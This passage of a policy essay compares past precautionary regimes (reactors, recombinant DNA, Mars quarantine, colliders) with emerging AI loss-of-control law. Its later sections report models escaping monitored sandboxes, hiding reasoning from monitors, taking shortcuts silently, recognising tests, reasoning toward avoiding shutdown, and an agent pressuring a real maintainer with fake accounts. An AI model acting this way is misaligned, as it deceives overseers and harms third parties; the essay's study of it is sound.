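| Measurable acceptance criterion | Yes, for design-basis accidents | For weakened microbes | No | In Europe, but not in the treaty |
| Expert consensus | No | On caution, but not on its degree | No | Broad, with some dissent |
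| Public participation | Yes, through hearings | Some, and more after 1976 | Little | Little |
| Regulator separate from promoter | Since 1975 | No | Partly, since 2026 | No |
| Bearable cost | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Mostly |
| Working route to revision | Yes, but often slow | Yes, after 1979 | Frequent replacement by the executive | For the COSPAR policy, but hardly for the treaty |

The **stated mechanism** of harm was strongest for reactors, where engineers could calculate each step from a broken pipe to a molten core. It was weakest for Martian organisms, yet Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty has lasted almost 60 years. Authorities can evidently impose a duty without knowing how the harm would happen, but they have more trouble narrowing it afterwards. NIH could relax its rules once experiments had cast doubt on particular steps towards harm, but COSPAR has no such experiments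 to justify relaxing its rules for Mars.

An acceptance criterion gives both sides the same number to argue about. One such number, the 1974 limit on cladding temperature, has outlasted the agency that wrote it. The NRC's "adequate protection" standard, Article IX and the current pathogen policy have no number. A rule can survive without one, but people then have to trust whoever interprets its wording.

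A number can also gain acceptance without being well founded, as Europe's one-in-a-million limit for Mars samples did.

**Expert consensus** was absent from the start in most of these fields. Some of the AEC's own engineers doubted its cooling calculations, and virologists have disagreed for over a decade about whether enhancing influenza is worth the risk. Asilomar came closest to agreement, but even there participants voted on how to proceed, since nobody knew how large the danger was. Authorities could act because enough experts took the danger seriously, even though others did not.

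**Public participation** could strengthen a rule or weaken the agency behind it. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the residents' review gave the recombinant DNA rules support that scientists could not have provided alone. The AEC's hearings on emergency cooling led to a stricter rule but exposed disagreements that damaged the agency. The public had little part in writing Article IX or the pathogen policies. Article IX survived anyway, perhaps because it has so far required almost nothing of most people. It will be harder for those at risk to accept when a government announces where it will store Martian soil.

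The early history of nuclear power shows most clearly the need for a **regulator separate from the promoter**. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history by a group that promotes energy innovation, describes the case of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. In 1956, before the AEC had finished its safety review, its chairman told Congress that he had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC then granted the construction permit, although its expert committee had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely.

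Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974, but a presidential commission found in 1979 that some of the AEC's "promotional philosophy" persisted at its regulatory successor, the NRC. NIH and NASA have each promoted and policed their own fields for decades, and their rules have lasted. But NASA's record during Apollo is a reason to doubt this arrangement, because the agency misled the public about a quarantine it had decided to breach.

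The recombinant DNA rules gained authority partly because they imposed a **bearable burden**. Scientists could keep working on safer experiments while the riskier ones waited. NASA, by contrast, gave up containment at the Apollo splashdown to protect the astronauts. The treaty duty remained in force, but NASA did not comply with it when the burden was greatest.

A **workable way to revise the rules** mattered most where evidence arrived quickly. NIH amended its Guidelines often once it had a procedure. The NRC was far slower to revise its cladding limits, but they remained in force. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty is almost impossible to amend, but it is so general that COSPAR can change the detailed guidance without amending it. Easy revision can also make rules hard to prepare for. The US government has replaced its pathogen policy repeatedly since 2014, and universities prepared for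 one version that never took effect.

None of the seven conditions was necessary for a rule to survive. This finding is weaker than it may seem, because a rule can last for decades without a serious test.

### Why legislatures neglect rare disasters

Wiener contrasts the tragedy of the commons, in which people deplete a shared resource such as a fishery, with a "tragedy of the uncommons", in which they neglect rare catastrophes. Societies can see fish stocks shrinking, learn from it and organise to protect them, but a rare catastrophe offers no such lessons. Besides the lack of examples to recall, Wiener gives two reasons for this neglect. People become numb to very large numbers of victims, so the prospect of a million deaths doesn't move them a thousand times as much as that of a thousand. The threat of punishment or lawsuits also has little effect, because after a large enough disaster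 the courts might not function and the company responsible could not pay.

The liability law of 1957 is a mild example of the last problem. It capped payments far below the AEC's worst case, so liability alone gave an operator little reason to consider damage above the cap when deciding how much to spend on safety.

If Wiener is right, the four regimes are exceptions that need explaining. In each, specialists raised the alarm and could take their concerns to an agency that already licensed, funded or ran the activity, without first having to persuade millions of voters. Public fear still mattered, particularly for reactors, but it mostly made existing controls stricter.

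The legal scholar Cass Sunstein worries as much about overreaction as about neglect. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he argues that people tend to swing between the two. They focus on how bad a vivid danger would be and give little thought to how likely it is, but they may treat a small risk as no risk when the danger isn't vivid.

Sunstein also criticises the strong version of the precautionary principle, under which governments must block an activity until someone proves it safe. Blocking an activity also has risks. A ban on nuclear power may mean more coal smoke, and a ban on virus research may delay a vaccine. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid both the activity and the ban, so it would give no guidance.

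Sunstein doesn't reject precaution against catastrophes, however. He proposes starting with the expected loss, then adding a margin because a catastrophe can do more damage than its direct losses suggest, for example by disrupting a whole society. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion and has a one in 100,000 chance of happening. The expected loss is:

1/100,000 × $10 trillion = $100 million

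A safeguard costing $1 billion would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a tenfold margin would be just enough to justify it. The size of the margin is a matter of judgement. If nobody can estimate the probability, Sunstein thinks it can be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, as long as it doesn't cost too much.

### Did nuclear safety rules cost lives?

Nuclear power is the best test of the objection that precaution can itself cause deaths, because its rules are old and strict and its main competitor, coal, was deadly. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an estimate that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 Americans in 2010, and puts the eventual death toll from Chernobyl at about 4,000. On those figures, delaying the replacement of a third of US coal power by one year would cause more deaths than Chernobyl did.

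That comparison leaves out evacuations and abandoned land. It also doesn't show that safety rules caused any such delay. Longstreth and colleagues report that the average time to obtain a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. The AEC's caseload had grown sixfold in the 1960s while its staff grew by only half, so some of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers. Construction also became slower. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first unit took six years from construction permit to operating licence, and the second took 13, from 1974 to 1987. The Three Mile Island accident and the new requirements that followed came in the middle of that period, but utilities had begun ordering fewer reactors before the accident.

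In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compiled the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States, rose more slowly in several other countries, and fell in South Korea, so rising costs are not inevitable with nuclear technology. Critics objected that the figures left out interest, which is a large expense when construction takes many years. The comparison also can't separate the effect of American safety rules from the effects of American management, lawsuits and varied reactor designs.

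A 2020 study led by Philip Eash-Gates found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase in American reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that. Workers on recent projects were also far less productive than the industry had expected. Some supervision costs may result from regulation, since inspectors require records and rework, so the study doesn't show exactly how much of the increase regulation caused.

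There is better evidence of deaths from a different kind of precaution, closing working reactors. After Fukushima, Japan's reactors shut down, electricity prices rose and people used less heating. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the resulting deaths in cold weather outnumbered those caused by the accident. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that Germany's nuclear phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly through pollution from the fossil-fuel plants that replaced the reactors.

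These studies make a strong case that precaution can cause deaths. They don't show that the emergency cooling rule or the blackout rule caused any, since both let reactors keep running. The objection is much stronger against a shutdown or an open-ended delay than against a requirement to install more equipment.

The usual idea of acceptance also leaves out the people who die from coal smoke. A nuclear regulator hears from plant owners and from neighbours who fear an accident, but nobody at a licensing hearing can identify the people who will breathe the pollution from a coal plant that stays open in place of a reactor. Owners and neighbours might therefore both accept a rule that does more harm than good.

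Critics have faulted the NRC both for being too strict and for being too lax. According to Longstreth and colleagues, a consultancy hired by utilities complained in 1994 that inspectors demanded more than the rules required. In 1997 a congressional watchdog criticised the agency for tolerating declining performance at some plants. Both complaints could be true, since an agency can enforce paperwork strictly while overlooking serious faults.

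### The colliders: a feared disaster without a duty

Authorities acted in all four cases. By contrast, some people feared that particle colliders would destroy the Earth, but no court or legislature imposed a duty to prevent it.

In 2000, Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island opened a collider, a machine that smashes particles together at very high energies. Before it opened, a group of physicists examined the fear that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* pointed out that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without converting it.

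CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, then built the more powerful Large Hadron Collider. Its management commissioned a safety review from five physicists, four of whom worked in CERN's own theory division. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, compared the machine with nature. They expected each of its two main detectors to record about 10¹⁷ proton collisions over its planned life. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have struck the Earth since it formed:

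3 × 10²² ÷ (2 × 10¹⁷) = 150,000

Nature had therefore run the whole experiment on Earth roughly 100,000 times, and the planet was still there.

The reviewers acknowledged a weakness in the comparison with cosmic rays. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so anything it creates flies onwards at great speed and might pass through the Earth, whereas two beams meeting head-on can create something slow enough to stay. The reviewers replied that tiny black holes would almost certainly evaporate at once. If they did not, most would carry an electric charge, and the Earth would have stopped those made by cosmic rays. Much denser bodies, such as white dwarfs and neutron stars, would have caught even the uncharged ones, and astronomers can see that such stars have survived.

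Opponents of CERN's collider went to court on both sides of the Atlantic. In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US government in Hawaii, arguing that it should have prepared an environmental impact statement. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case without deciding whether the collider was safe. The law requiring such statements covers only "major Federal actions", and the court found that US involvement didn't qualify. The United States had paid $531 million of an estimated $5.84 billion, or about 9%, and had no vote on CERN's council. The judge added that Congress had not passed the law to bring this scientific debate into federal court.

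The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) for a different reason. It held that Wagner had no right to sue, because a speculative fear is not an injury and an order against the US government would not have stopped CERN. The same court did review the risks of a pathogen laboratory in California under the same environmental law, according to ELR's case summary *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012). That laboratory belonged to the federal government, and its pathogens were known to exist. The court found that the government had looked hard enough at the danger of a terrorist attack or theft.

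The German case came closer to addressing the real dispute. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, wanted her government to press for lower collision energies until someone had disproved the danger by experiment. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) refused to take up her complaint but explained what would have obliged the state to act. As in the Kalkar case, the greater the potential harm, the lower the probability needed to trigger the state's duty. An apocalyptic accident must be "practically excluded" by current science. But the person giving the warning has to explain coherently how the disaster could happen, and can't just demand that the state refute it. Otherwise, anyone could stop any experiment by inventing a catastrophe. The court found that she could not give "a coherent account of how her fears would come about", as quoted in the news report *German fails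 to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010).

The court distinguished the collider from nuclear power, where everyone agreed that deadly radioactivity existed and the only dispute was whether engineers could contain it. This distinction is persuasive for reactors and pathogens but does not explain planetary protection, since nobody has shown that Martian organisms exist.

Other differences help to explain why Mars has a rule and colliders don't. Physicists could cite the survival of the Earth and dense stars as evidence that collisions were safe, while the similar argument from Martian meteorites doesn't fully cover fragile organisms in soft rock. Scientists inside the space programme asked for planetary protection, but the collider's opponents were mostly outsiders challenging a broad consensus. A Mars mission can also go ahead with better containment, whereas limiting the collider to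 energies older machines had already reached would have defeated much of its purpose.

CERN's legal position also mattered, because it has immunity from the courts of its member states and no single government controls it. Johnson (2009) notes in *The Black Hole Case* that jurisdictional obstacles had kept every collider lawsuit from reaching a judgment on the merits. Those obstacles might have blocked a well-founded complaint just as easily.

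A judge who did reach the merits would have had to weigh the harm on each side, as courts usually do when deciding whether to halt an activity temporarily. With eight billion lives at stake, a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth means 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-trillion chance means fewer than one. The ruling would therefore depend on which probability the judge accepted, and no witness could measure it. Johnson adds that every potential expert had a personal stake, either in a scientific career or in the planet's survival. He suggests that judges examine the people and institutions behind a safety claim for possible bias, and consider the chance that their theory or their work is faulty.

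In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, Wilson argues that early dismissals deny minority scientists a proper hearing, and that American courts make it nearly impossible to bring a challenge based on an improbable catastrophe. This criticism of the American rulings is fair, because they would block even a good argument about a machine outside US control. It is less fair to the German court, which left room for a coherent warning. The case for the collider's safety still rested on a review that CERN commissioned largely from its own staff. This probably made no difference, because the cosmic-ray argument is strong, but a review by an independent body would have been more reassuring.

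### How much four cases can support

Four regimes are too few to show which conditions matter most. If each of the seven conditions is either present or absent, there are 128 possible combinations, and four cases cover at most four of them. The cases also influenced one another. NIH oversaw both kinds of biological research, and space engineers borrowed fault trees and the one-in-a-million figure from other fields.

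Three of the regimes are American, and their success may depend on features of the United States, such as generous public funding of science and courts that let citizens challenge agencies. The German rulings and Britain's workplace law on genetic manipulation show that other legal systems could achieve similar results by different means. But Germany and Britain are also wealthy democracies with strong technical agencies.

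The choice of cases is another problem. Anderson-Samways and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly chosen precedents for AI by intuition. In their systematic ranking, the Environmental Protection Agency scored nearly twice as high as any other US agency, but it ran none of the regimes compared here. Rules that failed early are also harder to find than rules that lasted.

A few cases can still disprove a general claim. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty shows that lawmakers can impose a duty before they understand the mechanism of harm. The colliders show that fear of an enormous harm doesn't by itself produce a duty. Even within the successful regimes, authorities sometimes declined to act. Congress let its recombinant DNA bills die in the late 1970s, and the NRC dropped its plan for binding criteria on severe accidents in 1985.

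## What is known about AI loss of control, and which duties already exist

The European Union and several American states have passed laws on the catastrophic risks of AI, including the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. Nobody has publicly documented an AI system doing great damage while its operators were unable to stop it. Lawmakers relied on a theory of how that could happen, and researchers have since tested systems for the abilities it would require and reported a growing number of small incidents.

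### Why a trained system might resist correction

Developers train a model's behaviour rather than writing it out in advance. A program scores what the model does and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score can reward the wrong thing. In 2016, researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding points instead of progress around the course. The program learned to circle endlessly in a lagoon, hitting the same targets, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

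A program can also learn the wrong goal when it is rewarded for the right one. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program they had rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of a game level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program usually ignored it and ran to the end.

Operators could switch off either of these programs. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that a more capable system might try to prevent that, because very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and staying in operation. Suppose a system's only aim is to finish a task worth one point, and there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. The system therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown even though nobody gave it survival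 as a goal.

A penalty of more than 0.1 points for touching the switch would reverse the choice. But the penalty works only if training has made the system give it the intended weight, and the boat and coin examples show that training can fail to do this.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in certain simple mathematical environments, the best strategy for most possible goals is to keep options open, which includes avoiding shutdown. The theorem applies to agents that pursue a goal perfectly, and Turner has since warned against treating it as a prediction about trained systems. Today's language models learn from human writing and then from many different tasks, so they may not pursue any single long-term goal. The theory describes a plausible mechanism but does not show how likely training is to produce it.

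### Tests of whether oversight still works

If a system did resist correction, its developers would need to notice. They often use a second AI model as a monitor to review the first model's actions, the reasoning it writes down while working, or both. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tracked how well this works in the models it tests before release. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than expected.

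AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that AISI identified only by the codename DERWENT.

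These percentages leave out the runs in which a model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all of them:

0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 0.16

AISI tested a pre-release version of a model with its safeguards switched off, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a released model would try to avoid this kind of monitor. It is good evidence that models are getting better at avoiding it, although the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

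A developer can add a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, but that protection is weakening too, because models can do more without writing anything down, which leaves less for the monitor to read. AISI gave models mathematics problems and stopped them from writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the best earlier model had managed problems that would take about six minutes.

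Recent models were also better at leaving specific content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

Developers can make the problem worse by accident. Google examined a small training run, separate from any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had affected the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the model's answers rose by 26% during the run, while talk of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. At the start the model took 11.2% of its shortcuts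 without mentioning them, and by the end it took 36.4% that way. If the signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts it took, the number it took silently roughly quadrupled:

1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1

In a comparable run where the scoring program couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

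### When a model recognises the test

Sceptics object that many of these tests are contrived. Researchers invent the situation, supply a motive and sometimes tell the model to misbehave, so the results may depend on how the test is written. Some evidence supports this. According to a reader's comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, the study found that Google's models committed less sabotage when the instructions omitted phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" and "sandboxed environment". Such phrases could make a model act out a familiar story about rogue machines.

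But they could also reveal to the model that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research group IAPS, reports that leading models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond. For example, a model might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities or appear more cooperative than it is.

Anthropic found signs in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had privately considered that it might be in a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the share was highest in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as resisting shutdown. OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, according to the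 model's system card, a safety report published with it in November 2026.

How much a safety test reveals depends on how often the model recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognized none of 1,000 tests, the developer would expect ten failures. If it recognized 29% of them, the developer would expect about seven, which would still reveal the problem. If it recognized 95%, the expected number would be 0.5, and the developer would probably see no failures.

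Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. In the Gemini study, some models apparently concluded that the test measured their skill at deception and that they ought to pass it. Researchers therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming every result is too favourable.

### Incidents outside the script

Several incidents in 2026 involved real people and organisations, so they partly answer the objection about contrived settings. In July, AISI was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks and had given them internet access, as a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against people and systems unconnected to the test. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody had told it to deceive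 a real person. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

Abdullahi (2026) reports in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* that Anthropic and OpenAI agents took 19 unauthorized actions during UK AI tests. Both companies had already disclosed cases in which their models got past restrictions during hacking tests, according to Alspach (2026) in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*.

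AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI then made: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designs them. AISI resumed most of the work around the start of October.

In an earlier case, AISI gave a model a hacking task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. This attempt set off a security alert, but AISI found no damage or leak.

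*Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) is a security firm's review of a reported series of incidents between March and September 2026. The firm concluded that OpenAI agents had probably been doing an ordinary task, looking up health and other statistics, when they worked around their restrictions and probed outside websites, including some belonging to governments. It spent only 48 hours on the review and used only public data, so it could not establish whether the agents had reached anything sensitive.

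These events count as deviations, the mildest degree of loss of control, and as precursor events. In the AISI and company tests, the agents had instructions to attack something and went beyond the permitted targets. That is a serious failure to respect limits, but much less serious than forming a plan to escape human control. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that as of December 2025 AISI had no evidence of models spontaneously underperforming on tests or trying to copy themselves. The 2026 incidents were of a different kind, so they don't overturn that finding.

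Some behaviour may also be improving. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This may mean that training has improved, but models could also appear to cheat less because they recognise more often when they are being tested.

### What forecasters expect

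Expert estimates of the chance of a permanent loss of control range from far below 1% to near certainty. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 10%. It asked others how likely AI was to cause the same outcome for any reason, and their median answer was 5%. The second possibility includes the first and so can't be less likely, which means the answers depended heavily on the wording or on who answered.

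In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had AI specialists debate the question for months with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary political and economic events. The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as high. The debate hardly narrowed the gap. Both studies are old for this field.

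Nobody can derive such numbers from past cases. A forecaster has to judge how capable AI will become, whether it will resist control, and whether people will notice in time to respond. Good measurements exist only for the first.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. It calls this the time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that it was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, it would grow about tenfold:

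2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

A tenfold increase would turn a 27-hour time horizon into 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. But models are weaker at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. A forecast that only extends the time horizon could therefore predict too early a date for AI doing research by itself.

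AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the time people have to fix problems of control. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, found no significant acceleration of Google's AI research as a whole, although AI was automating parts of it.

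In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) extended METR's estimate and suggested that AI might be less than a year from fully improving itself. Mowshowitz expects such a rapid change would probably kill everyone, but concedes that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could meet an obstacle. The doubling of speed is based on uncertain measurements, but the step from faster research to human extinction is inferred from the theory.

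### The European duties

The EU's AI Act has bound developers of the most powerful general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

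The articles on these models do not mention loss of control. An introductory recital, which helps courts interpret the Act but imposes no duty, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 includes loss of control among the four risks that every signatory must assess, and defines it as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed.

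Developers can choose whether to sign the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta declined and must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories must write a safety framework, test each model for the listed risks, and send a report to the EU's AI Office. They must normally also let qualified outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. If a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, leave the company without permission, the developer has five days to file an initial report, even if the model copied itself out.

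### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, including a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

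The main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with their affiliates, earn over $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. A developer may change the framework but must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

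Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

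New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows California's wording on catastrophic risk and applies to developers of similar size. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

In July 2026, Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028.

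| Law | Duties begin | Main group covered | Outside check on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Developers of models presumed risky above 10²⁵ calculations | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | None required, but the framework must cover the use of outside assessors |
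| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developers of similar size | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million under the European rules, while California could seek $1 million per violation.

### Is there a line a model must not cross?

No legislature has set a measurable limit on loss of control that a model must meet. The EU Code comes closest, because signatories must define measurable levels of risk, explain which levels they consider acceptable, and hold back a model that exceeds the acceptable levels. But each company sets its own levels, subject to review by the AI Office. In California, a company also writes its own thresholds and breaks the law if it ignores them. A cautious company could therefore take on a stricter legal duty than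 a careless one.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but later amendments removed that ban. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to stop certain "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but that duty depends on what a system is for, not on how capable it is.

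Publication still has some value without a fixed limit, because outsiders can notice what a company has left out. In autumn 2026, for example, Cheng noted that Anthropic's public safety roadmap contained no goal for alignment.

The incident rules would not cover some of the most informative events. SB 53 probably would not have required a report on Mythos 5's supply-chain attempt even if the attempt had happened at Anthropic, since nobody was hurt and the model deceived a software maintainer rather than its developer. Regulators could still learn of such events through voluntary disclosures, as they did from AISI's.

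Duties that begin only at release would also miss the risks of internal use, and METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) calls for duties that begin earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, expects a capable misaligned model to do harm "during training or internal evals already", as quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). SB 53 partly meets this concern by requiring a large developer's framework to cover the risks of internal use, including those from "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

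Britain has no comparable law. Developers voluntarily submit models to its institute, AISI, which produced much of the test evidence. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that after the July incident, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended this arrangement but did not rule out legislation.

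## Where the comparison with AI loss of control holds and where it fails

People were comparing AI with earlier feared technologies long before today's systems existed. Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015) compared the fear of AI with the fear of recombinant DNA in the 1970s. It concluded that the scientists who predicted disaster were wrong, but also that biologists prevented a disaster by being extremely careful. These two lessons are hard to combine. Among people who cite the precedents today, some want binding limits on AI now, some think AI lacks what made the older rules workable, and others would begin with duties to disclose and test.

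### A limit on risk, set before release

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NDTV in February 2026 that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". A developer would have to show that the risk of losing control was below the limit before deploying a system, according to a column in The New World. In a June 2026 Guardian article, summarised by AInauten, Russell called for licences and minimum safety standards like those for nuclear power, aircraft and buildings. He says the head of one AI company told him privately that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would be the best case, because it would make governments regulate.

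The limit would depend on the harm. In Stellar Moments' account of a question-and-answer session, Russell suggests that the limit for human extinction might be a one in 100 million chance per year. With eight billion people alive, that still means 80 expected deaths a year, not counting people not yet born.

Russell's comparison makes nuclear regulation look stricter than it is. The New World gives the accepted risk of a meltdown as one in a million per year, and *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) reports Russell's figure as one in ten million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) gives a much looser US benchmark for serious core damage, one in 10,000 per year. The NRC treats such figures only as guidance, and the worldwide record is even worse, with about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. Russell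 is asking AI developers for far more than reactor owners have ever shown. The nuclear precedent doesn't justify this stricter demand, though the demand may still be right because a meltdown can't kill everyone.

AI companies object that they don't know how to comply with any numerical limit. Russell replies that this argument "wouldn't go down too well for nuclear power". But the Atomic Energy Commission once accepted a similar argument, licensing reactors for years while conceding that nobody knew how likely the worst accident was.

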